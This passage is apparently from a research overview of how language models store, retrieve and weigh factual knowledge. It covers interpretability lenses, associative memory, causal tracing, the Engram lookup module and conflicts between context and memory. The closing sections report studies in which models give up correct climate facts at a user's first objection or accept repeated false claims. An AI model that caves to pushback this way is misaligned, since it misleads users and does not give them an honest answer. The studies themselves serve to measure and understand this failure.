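*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens, requires no true-or-false labels. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the hidden state would alter the final hidden states at the same point in the text and later. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave a matrix **J**, which they used like this:

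lens(**h**) = softmax(**W** norm(**Jh**))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and **W** is the model's table for scoring tokens. The result is a ranked list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Each word also has its own direction, which the researchers can strengthen or weaken.

When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model had relied on that component. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

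The researchers also located these unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied the same concept. They split the average into a part made up of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping them changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the word directions fixed. When the model had to name something it had been told to think of, swapping the word directions brought the new item into its top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A probe can thus read a concept from a part of the hidden state that has little effect on what the model says.

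Information outside the word directions can still affect other behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude text with lines of about equal length and asked it to continue. It broke its lines in the right places, but no line lengths appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the breaks. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. In another test, they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French and suggested Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

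In these experiments, the line length clearly guided the model's writing, but it was represented in a form that the model could report only when the question called for it. A model's failure to state something therefore doesn't show that the information is absent, or even that it is unused.

The researchers built the lens from effects on the output, so part of its link to the model's reports is built in. The changes to multi-step answers are stronger evidence. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which would exclude many names. The company that makes the models also ran the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but that isn't an independent test of the main findings.

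None of these swaps tested the kind of hidden knowledge that Inside-Out measured. Researchers could test it by shifting Gemma's hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model then answers "Volvo Buses" instead of "BMW". The probe's ranking shows that Gemma's hidden states contain information that separates the two answers, but only a test like this could show whether Gemma uses that information when answering.

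## How a stored fact becomes a word in the output

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about a fact, but not how that information came out of the weights or how it affects the next word. To explain these steps, some researchers treat the network as an associative memory, a store that returns a value when it receives a matching key. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, give the example of someone who has visited Paris and thinks of the Eiffel Tower on hearing the city's name, where the city is the key and the tower is the value.

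### A memory that leaks

In the simplest version, each key and each value is a vector (a list of numbers), and the memory is a single matrix. To store a pair, the program multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key and adds the resulting table to the matrix:

**S** = Σ **v**ᵢ**k**ᵢᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by one of the keys then gives:

**Sk**ᵢ = (**k**ᵢ · **k**ᵢ)**v**ᵢ + Σ (**k**ⱼ · **k**ᵢ)**v**ⱼ, with the sum taken over all the other pairs

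The dot product **k**ⱼ · **k**ᵢ measures how much two keys overlap. If every key has length 1, its overlap with itself is 1, so the first term is exactly the right value. The second term is leakage from the other pairs. It is zero if all the keys are at right angles to one another. But if each key is a vector of 1,000 numbers, at most 1,000 keys can be at right angles to one another, so a matrix that holds more pairs than that must have some leakage.

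Suppose the memory links Oasis to the Boardwalk and five other Manchester bands, all invented, to the Haçienda. Each of the five bands' keys overlaps with the key for Oasis by 0.3. When the memory receives the key for Oasis, the Boardwalk scores 1 and the Haçienda scores 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If these are the only candidates, softmax gives the Haçienda, the wrong club, a probability of 62%. The right fact is still in the matrix and contributes the same score of 1 as it would if it were the only fact stored.

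The Boardwalk would win if there were only three similar bands, giving the Haçienda a score of 0.9, or if the five bands had played at five different clubs, which would score only 0.3 each. Leakage therefore favours an answer that many similar subjects share. Such an answer is usually of the right kind, in this case a Manchester club, so the error reads as fluently as a correct answer would.

This shows how a fluent error could arise, not that any particular model's errors arise this way. Training adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes rather than simply adding up pairs, and it can reduce them by moving similar keys apart or cancelling some of the leakage.

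A matrix can store many associations despite leakage, because the right word only has to score higher than every other word. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the number of associations a matrix can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, so it can hold far more than 1,000 pairs. The proof assumes random keys and a different value for each key. If many keys share a value, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about the length of the keys, which fits the example of the five bands.

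### Two kinds of memory in a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers each have two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token's hidden state separately. Zhong and colleagues show that both can work as associative memories. In attention, the keys and values come from the text in the context, and the program discards them when it finishes. In the feed-forward part they are rows of the weights, so they remain after training:

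feed-forward(**x**) = Σ max(0, **k**ᵢ · **x**) **v**ᵢ

The two parts differ in how well they suppress leakage. Attention divides each overlap by the square root of how many numbers the key contains, then raises *e* to the power of the result. A typical random key of 64 numbers has an overlap of about 64 with itself, which becomes 8 after the division. Five other keys with 0.3 times that overlap get 2.4 each. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,980 and 5 × *e*^2.4 is about 55, the right value receives 98% of the weight.

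The feed-forward formula only turns negative overlaps into zero. The overlaps in the example are all positive, so the Haçienda would still win by 1.5 to 1. In this simplified picture, a network can retrieve a fact from the prompt more precisely than one from its weights.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that a simplified attention network, as it learns facts, passes through a stage in which its output depends only on the relation and not on the subject. At this stage, the network gives the same probability distribution over capitals for every country. Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a similar baseline, which gave the relation's most common answer for every subject.

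### From the subject to the last word

A transformer layer updates the hidden state at each position by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the network predicts the next word from the hidden state at "by". Only attention can move information between positions, so any information about Beats Music that the weights add at the name's position has to reach "by" through attention.

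In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and blocked parts of the computation to see what changed.

The researchers found that the early layers add related information to the hidden state at the subject's last token. To read this information, they applied the model's final scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Before the first layer, this share was about 4%, measured on the average of the subject's token vectors. Removing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward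 parts at this position cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last position separately. When the researchers blocked the last position's attention to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in later layers. The network therefore seems to collect the relation first and then use it to select a fact about the subject.

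Attention usually makes this selection. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output in at least one layer ranked the eventual answer above every other word. In the subject's hidden state, the same word ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was picking one attribute out of many. Feed-forward parts at the last position did the same for 31.3% of the prompts, sometimes after attention had already done so. The hidden state after the last layer, which contains all these additions, determines which word scores highest.

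These experiments describe successful recall and don't show where failed recall goes wrong. The scoring step was designed for the last layer, so its readings of early hidden states are only approximate. The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they change what the network computes.

### Whether a fact has a location

Researchers often ask which weights hold a fact, partly because they would like to edit it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing, which Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied to 17 models. It has three steps:

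1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the right answer becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved component, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

If noise lowers the probability of "Boardwalk" from 0.67 to 0.05 and restoring one component raises it to 0.35, that component has an effect of 0.30 (these numbers are invented). In GPT models, feed-forward components in the early layers have large effects at the subject's last token.

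A large effect doesn't prove that the fact is stored only there. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing weights elsewhere can also change a fact. Geva and colleagues found evidence that attention stores some facts. In 30% of the cases where attention in GPT-2 extracted the answer, the weights of a single attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) already linked a token of the subject to that answer. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts mainly in attention or mainly in its feed-forward layer, so the architecture alone doesn't determine where a fact must be.

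Choe and colleagues tested whether the pattern in GPT models holds for newer families. When they restored components in Qwen2.5 models, early attention had unusually large effects. They then checked this result by severing, which puts the noisy output of one part back into a restored run. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

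| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, feed-forward parts matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. When they removed attention from five consecutive early layers, the Qwen model's top words became much less related to the subject. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

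The result shows that recall requires early attention, but it doesn't show that early attention stores the fact. Early attention also joins the tokens of a name. If it can't connect "Wales" to "Princess of", the feed-forward layers will receive the wrong key and return the wrong facts. The models don't divide neatly by family either, since Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention while Llama 3.1 8B depended on feed-forward parts. None of the 17 models has more than 14 billion weights, so the leading systems of 2026 may work differently.

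### Signals that a name is familiar

An associative memory always returns a result, even when it hasn't stored the answer. If the matrix in the Manchester example had never stored anything about Oasis, the key for Oasis would still return the Haçienda with a score of 1.5. To report that it has no answer, a model needs some other signal that the answer is missing.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signals with sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, chosen from a large set. Some of these directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text. The researchers found directions that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film.

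Changing these directions affected whether a chat model refused to answer, so they play a causal role in refusal. Ferrando and colleagues had trained the autoencoders on the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, and they infer that the later training made use of an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the last position, so they can influence whether the model extracts a fact as well as whether it refuses.

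This suggests how a model could confidently invent a fact. A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about its owner. It may have been trained on thousands of pages about Oasis without learning where the band first played. If the familiar name suppresses a refusal, the attention heads will read from a hidden state that doesn't contain the right venue. Leakage from similar bands can then supply a club, and the output won't show where it came from.

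DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai could be a case of this kind, since a model may well recognise a published researcher whose birthday was not in its training data. That is only a guess, because the birthday test did not examine hidden states. A model may also make the opposite error and refuse to give a fact it has stored because it fails to recognise an unusual spelling of a name.

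### Why two known facts may fail to combine

A model may have stored the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Some of these failures are ordinary recall errors. If the model recalls each fact 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will recall both only 81% of the time. A score below 81% on the combined question would suggest that the model also has difficulty combining the facts.

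Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found that the network resolves "the performer of Imagine" to Lennon in its early layers and starts retrieving his spouse only in later ones. They propose that the network can fail to answer because those later layers may no longer contain the knowledge needed.

If a prompt names Lennon directly, his name passes through every layer, including the early feed-forward parts that add facts about him. If the network has to work out the name first, Lennon may not appear in the hidden state until, for example, layer 20 of 40. Information can't go back to layer 5 during the same computation. If the link from Lennon to Ono is available only in the early layers, the model can't use it, even though it has both that link and the fact that identifies Lennon.

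Writing down the intermediate answer removes this obstacle. Once "John Lennon" is part of the context, the network processes the name from the first layer when it predicts the next token. This may be one reason thinking helps with multi-step questions. It can't be the main reason thinking helps with simple facts, which have no intermediate answer to write down.

Newer models can often do both steps without writing down the first. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced an intermediate concept that Claude had not written down, for example by changing "spider" to "ant", the final answer changed to match more than half the time. In those cases, the later layers must have been able to use the new concept. The swaps don't measure how often the models answer two-step questions correctly, and a failed swap doesn't show that the second step started too late.

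### Engram: a memory the network can look up

An ordinary transformer uses several layers to work out what a name refers to. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, cite an earlier analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the hidden state at "Wales" represented a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it represented a royal title, but it did not identify Diana until layer 6.

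The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, designed a module called Engram that looks up such phrases directly. At each position, it takes two sequences, the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. A fixed formula called a hash converts each sequence into a row number in a large table of learned vectors. Different sequences can share a row, so the module uses eight hashes for each length. Two sequences that share a row under one hash will rarely do so under all eight.

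The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so "Princess of Wales" retrieves the same vectors in every text. The network then decides how much of the result to use:

α = σ(norm(**h**) · norm(**k**) / √*d*)

Here **h** is the current hidden state, **k** is a key that the network computes from the retrieved vectors, and *d* is their length. The function σ, also used in the formula for linear probes, turns the match score into a number α between 0 and 1. The network computes a value **v** from the same vectors and, apart from a small smoothing step, adds α**v** to the hidden state. A match score of 2 lets through 88% of the value, and a score of −3 lets through 5%. This gate can suppress a retrieved meaning that doesn't fit the context.

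Engram doesn't store complete answers to most questions. In "Oasis played their first gig at the", the last three words, "gig at the", don't identify the band. The lookup can add information about a name at the name's own position, but attention still has to select the right attribute and move it to the last position. In Geva and colleagues' terms, Engram can take over some of the subject enrichment but not the answer extraction.

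Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks but uses only a few for any one token. The unused blocks take up space but add no computation. The researchers moved some of the weights from the blocks to the lookup table, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed.

Giving the memory about 20–25% of the spare weights worked best. In the larger of two experiments, this reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, so the model gave the actual next token a probability about 1.4% higher on average. Giving most of the spare weights to memory removed the advantage, because a lookup table can't replace computation that depends on context.

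They then trained two models with 26.7 billion weights on the same text, one of them with 5.7 billion of those weights in Engram.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about people, works and places) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| DROP (reading passages) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

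The gains were smaller on the two tests of plain factual recall than on reading and reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work that the lookup saves the model. Hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model, so more layers remained for later steps. The extra layers might also help a network that would otherwise resolve the first of two facts too late, but these tests don't isolate two-step recall.

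### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues tested what Engram contributes by turning off its output in a trained model and leaving everything else unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29–44% of its original performance, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer, it kept 81–93%. They conclude that Engram is the main store of knowledge held in the model's parameters and that reading comprehension relies mostly on attention.

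The contrast is good evidence that recalling facts and reading them from a passage depend on different parts of this network, but weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. If the TriviaQA figure applies to the model in the table, turning Engram off reduced its score from 50.7 to about 15, far below the 48.8 of the model that never had Engram. An ordinary network can evidently hold most of these facts without a lookup table. The Engram model may have stored them in Engram instead, or it may have kept some in its other weights and lost the signals it needed to find them.

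Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that switching off the table puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. A fairer test would remove the table and then train the rest of the network briefly on text without the tested facts. If the facts came back, they must have been stored in the remaining weights.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that knowledge and reasoning tasks also produce systematically different internal patterns in ordinary networks. They make no causal claims, so their results can't show which part of a network stores the facts.

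### When the lookup gets in the way

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (August 2026), Bi, Chen and colleagues added Engram memory modules to two existing models and tested the models on laboratory procedures and chemistry. The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, with and without the modules, before any other specialised training.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | With memory | Qwen3-8B | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
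| Answering questions about a procedure | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Putting its steps in order | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Finding errors in it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Editing a molecule | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Understanding a molecule | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The memory helped each model with different tasks and made Qwen2.5-7B worse at understanding molecules. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, especially in chemistry. The harm was much clearer when the researchers combined the memory with specialised training on Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy on questions about procedures was 0.39, compared with 0.60 after the same training without the memory.

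The effect also depended on how the original model had behaved. On questions that model had answered inconsistently, turning on the memory raised scores by about 2 points in biology but lowered them by about 4 in chemistry. On chemistry questions where the original model's reasoning had gone wrong, it raised scores by 4.7 points. Bi and colleagues suggest that the lookup can supply a missing association but can also introduce a misleading shortcut into reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded.

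They therefore built a router that uses features of a question to decide, before the model answers, whether to turn the memory on. In the three tasks for which they show this comparison, the router did better than turning the memory on equally often at random, so the choice of questions mattered. But they tuned the router separately for each task and model, and it may not work on new kinds of questions. They also added the memory to models already trained without it, whereas DeepSeek's models had Engram from the start of training. Adding the memory late may partly explain its harmful effects.

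## When memory and context disagree

A language model uses both the facts stored in its weights and the text in its context to produce each word. Both sources change the scores of the same candidate words, and the output depends only on the totals.

Suppose the context contains the false statement that Oasis played their first gig at King Tut's in Glasgow. The weights add 3 points to the score for the Boardwalk, the correct venue, and the passage adds 2 to the score for King Tut's. If there are no other candidates, softmax gives the Boardwalk a probability of 73%. If a more emphatic passage adds 4 points instead, that probability falls to 27%, although the weights still add 3 to the Boardwalk's score. Real networks don't keep the two contributions so separate.

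Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the context contradicts a model's parametric memory. The term applies only if the model has stored an answer. If the model never learned where Oasis first played, the passage about King Tut's has no stored answer to override.

### Why studies name different winners

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) starts from two results that seem incompatible. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in passages with a wrong name, and their models still gave the memorised answer about 47% of the time. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

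Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence. A passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original name, while a passage written around the false answer has no such mismatch. *Three Regimes* adds that later studies mixed up three situations in which different things decide the outcome:

- The model sees a document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
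- The model has already given its own answer when it sees a document that contradicts it. How well the model knows the fact matters most.
- The prompt states which source to use. The instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about films, books and other creative works, sorted into thirds by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with a one-sentence false claim. One, for example, was that *Breaking Bad* was directed by the film-maker John Farrow, who died decades before it was made. The table shows how often five models adopted the false claim, and its second column gives their accuracy without any claim. All figures are percentages.

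| Model | Right with no claim | Claim alone, obscure facts | Claim alone, famous facts | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 71 |

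The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions, and it evidently leaves out replies that gave neither answer.

When the conversation contained only the false claim, four of the models adopted it almost every time, however famous the subject. When the conversation also contained the model's own answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 still adopted the false claim for about 95% of the obscure facts, but for only 71–72% of the famous ones. Gemini's rate hardly changed, though it rejected most of the false claims when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

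The model's earlier answer is also part of the context, so these tests don't purely set memory against context. Some of the resistance may come from a tendency to agree with text already in the conversation. A control could put an invented answer in the model's earlier reply and measure how strongly the model resists changing it. The effect of fame is better evidence that the weights matter, since the conversation has the same form for famous and obscure subjects. But the model may have hedged its answers about obscure subjects, which would make those answers easier to override.

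A larger difficulty with the second column is that some models may have only exchanged one wrong name for another, which does not involve abandoning any knowledge. Without any claim, the models got only 40–62% of the questions right, and presumably a smaller share of the obscure ones. When Jeripity Venkata used a single prompt that told Llama its previous answer, Llama adopted the false claim for 83% of the facts it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference between the two groups in that test.

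*Three Regimes* does not test the coherence explanation. Its false claims were sentences with no supporting detail, and most models accepted them anyway. The 2021 and 2023 models also differed in size and training, which could explain part of the gap between Longpre's result and Xie's.

In a more direct test, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, false statements about capitals, authors, companies and similar subjects. Replacing a one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

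Coherent supporting text made every model more likely to follow the false claim. Length alone doesn't explain this, because unrelated text had no consistent effect. When the researchers put a text about plant cells between the claim and the question, one Pythia model followed the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. But in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same text made the false answer less common, by as much as 39 percentage points.

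Most of the other patterns in the 31 models have exceptions. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, but partly because small ones had not memorised the answers. None of the GPT-2 models could say who wrote the books, even with no false claim in the context. Facts about frequently mentioned countries were clearly harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Their measure of frequency may also fit Qwen's training data poorly.

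The form of the question could matter more than any of these. Replacing "What is the capital of ...?" with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of ..." shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much a model relies on its context.

### When the context ought to win

Argentina were the men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Fouilhé and colleagues use this example to show why a model should often rely on its context rather than its memory, since a model trained before the final can learn the result only from its context. But relying on context can also lead a model to replace a fact it had right with a false sentence from a web page.

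Whether following the context is correct depends on the task, on the source and on whether the fact could have changed since training:

| Case | What the answer should follow |
|---|---|
| A user asks what a contract says about payment | The contract, even if its terms are unusual |
| A reliable report gives the result of a recent election | The report |
| An anonymous page gives a new birthplace for a historical figure | Memory, with a mention of the page's claim |
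| A user objects to an established fact without giving a reason | Memory |

Following the context most of the time is a success in the first two cases and a failure in the others. Every claim in Jeripity Venkata's experiment was false, so a model that rejected all new information would have scored perfectly on resisting false claims. A fair test would also include true updates and measure how often the model accepts them, as well as how often it rejects falsehoods.

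The same limit applies to instructions. Telling the three commercial models to use their own knowledge cut their acceptance of false claims from nearly 100% to 6–12%. For practical systems, Jeripity Venkata proposes a milder instruction telling a model to check unverified sources against what it knows. These tests don't show how many true updates such a model would reject, or whether the instruction would still work against someone trying to defeat it.

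### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Attention can copy an answer from the context or retrieve one that the weights have added to the subject's hidden state. Some earlier studies identified "context heads" and "memory heads", attention heads that seemed to specialise in one of these roles. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Gaotang Li and co-authors found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly. Changing several heads at once also didn't produce the sum of their separate effects. The labels therefore describe what a head does under certain prompts, and turning off the "context heads" isn't a reliable way to make a model use its memory.

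Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed hidden states instead of individual heads. They built pairs of sentences that contain the same wrong answer. For the question of which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence claims that the ridge is in the Americas, while the other mentions the Americas only as a source of garden seeds. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the wrong answer's tokens and subtracted one average from the other:

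**v** = average for irrelevant sentences − average for relevant sentences

Adding **v** to a hidden state makes the wrong answer look irrelevant, which should push the model towards recall, while subtracting it should push the model towards copying. In three small models, subtracting three times **v** was enough to induce copying and worked at several places in the prompt. Restoring recall required adding thirty times **v**, which worked only at the wrong answer's tokens and made the output much less fluent.

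"Easier" here refers to the size and place of the push, not to how often copying succeeded. On PopQA, the strong push restored the right answer in 66% of cases for Gemma 2 2B, about 74% for T5Gemma 2B and 25% for OLMo 2 1B. The peak rates for induced copying were lower in all three models.

Part of the asymmetry may also come from the prompt. Farahani and colleagues told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if it was absent or unclear. A push towards recall therefore had to overcome an instruction that already favoured copying. Repeating the test with a neutral prompt would show how much the prompt contributes.

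A real asymmetry is also plausible because copying needs only a route to a word already in the context, while recall requires the network to ignore that word and then complete all the steps that retrieve a fact from the weights.

### The same claim with more or less authority

A push thirty times the normal difference can change an answer without showing how the model usually chooses. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, 2026) therefore used only values that occur naturally. They kept a false claim the same and varied how much authority the prompt gave it. One prompt included the sentence "The grass is definitely purple," and another included "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Each was followed by a request for the colour of the grass, and the researchers compared the scores of 12 colours.

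Qwen2.5-7B answered "purple" or the equivalent false colour in 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones. To find what produced this gap, the researchers took four steps:

1. They wrote high- and low-authority prompts in which the claim was true, so that memory and context agreed.
2. At each of eight layers, they subtracted the average low-authority hidden state from the average high-authority one. The result, scaled to length 1, is the authority direction **s**.
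3. They ran matched pairs of prompts with false claims and measured how far each hidden state **h** lay along this direction, *z* = **s** · **h**.
4. They exchanged the two values of *z* within each pair, left the rest of each hidden state alone, and let the network finish its computation.

For a prompt whose own value is *z*₁ and whose partner's value is *z*₂, the exchange is:

new **h** = **h** + (*z*₂ − *z*₁)**s**

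Using true claims in the first step matters because a direction found from conflicting prompts could represent the choice of answer instead of the authority of the claim.

The exchange made the low-authority prompts produce more false answers and the high-authority prompts fewer. It closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect.

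These percentages add the changes in both kinds of prompt. Suppose the exchange moves Qwen's two rates from 90% and 14% to 64% and 40% (the last two are invented). The gap shrinks from 76 points to 24, a 68% reduction, but each rate has moved only about a third of the way to the other's starting value. If authority worked entirely through these values, the two rates would change places and the reduction would be 200%. The three models' results therefore correspond to average shifts of 34%, 28% and 15% of the original gap.

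The exchange shows that the models use this information when they choose an answer, at least on questions about colours. The evidence is strongest for Qwen. In Llama, the authority direction was only 1.2 times as effective as the best of one set of control directions, and in OLMo the margin was slight.

Much of the effect must depend on other parts of the hidden state. When Shih and colleagues added three more directions in Qwen, the average shift on new facts rose from 33% to 84% of the gap. But directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in two thirds of the trials, so the added directions may not represent authority.

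The models responded to several signs of authority besides the words "definitely" and "rumor", including the credibility of the source, cited evidence and whether others agreed. But a speaker's confidence had little effect. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's behaviour by only about one percentage point.

### A direction that can be read but does little

The authority direction learned from colour questions didn't work well elsewhere. On questions about what objects are made of, it closed 8.5% of Qwen's gap, compared with 57% for a direction learned from the material questions themselves. Inserting values measured on colour prompts along that second direction closed 68%. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The values seem to encode little more than whether authority is high or low, and the direction along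 which they must be inserted depends on the task.

A test with facts about countries and American states showed an even sharper difference between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses to answer. A direction learned on one set of facts distinguished high- from low-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.995, where guessing would score 0.5. But swapping values along that direction at any single layer hardly affected the answers. It changed the rate of following the context by at most 0.014 and 0.038, whereas authority normally changed it by 0.45 and 0.49.

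A made-up example shows how this can happen. A hidden state has two numbers, which are (3, 2) for high-authority prompts and (0, 0) for low-authority prompts. A probe that reads only the first number separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. But if the later layers use only the second number to choose an answer, swapping the first number between prompts doesn't change the answer. Because the two numbers rise and fall together in ordinary prompts, probing alone can't show which one affects the answer.

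The comparison between tasks isn't quite even, because the successful exchanges changed eight layers, while the exchange with countries and states changed only one layer at a time. Another layer may restore information removed at one layer. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exchanges might have had more effect.

### Repetition and pressure

In a long conversation, the context includes all of the user's earlier claims and any model responses that agree with them. A false statement can therefore gain influence through repetition, even without new evidence.

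University of Arizona News' *Study* describes tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in long conversations. Newer systems have replaced all seven, so the results don't describe the models people used in late 2026. When the researchers repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible to false statements about obscure topics, which agrees with the effect of fame in Jeripity Venkata's results.

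Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a pattern that the researchers call reverberation. This could happen by chance, even if repeating the statement doesn't make the model more likely to accept it. If a model has an independent 10% chance of accepting a statement on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of accepting it at least once in ten attempts. Presenting the statement in ten separate conversations would show how much of the alternation comes from chance.

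UNESCO and University College London presented the climate study at the COP31 conference in November 2026, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues. Down To Earth's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* adds figures to the finding that all 15 models gave way under repeated objections. Sustained disagreement lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points on claims that the models had first answered correctly. About 80% of the concessions came at the first objection, before the user had offered credentials or invented evidence.

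Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports instead that the models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. That would have lowered accuracy by about 80 points at the first objection, so the 80% must be the share of all concessions that the models made at that point. On that reading, accuracy fell by about 26 points after the first objection and by only about 7 more after all the later arguments.

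A bare objection contains almost no information about the climate, so a model that gives way to it is clearly following the context when it should rely on memory. Authority had a more limited effect. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* reports that the models' accuracy didn't change when users merely introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or sceptics. A false claim attributed to a supposed climate scientist lowered it by up to 12.9 points in a single exchange.

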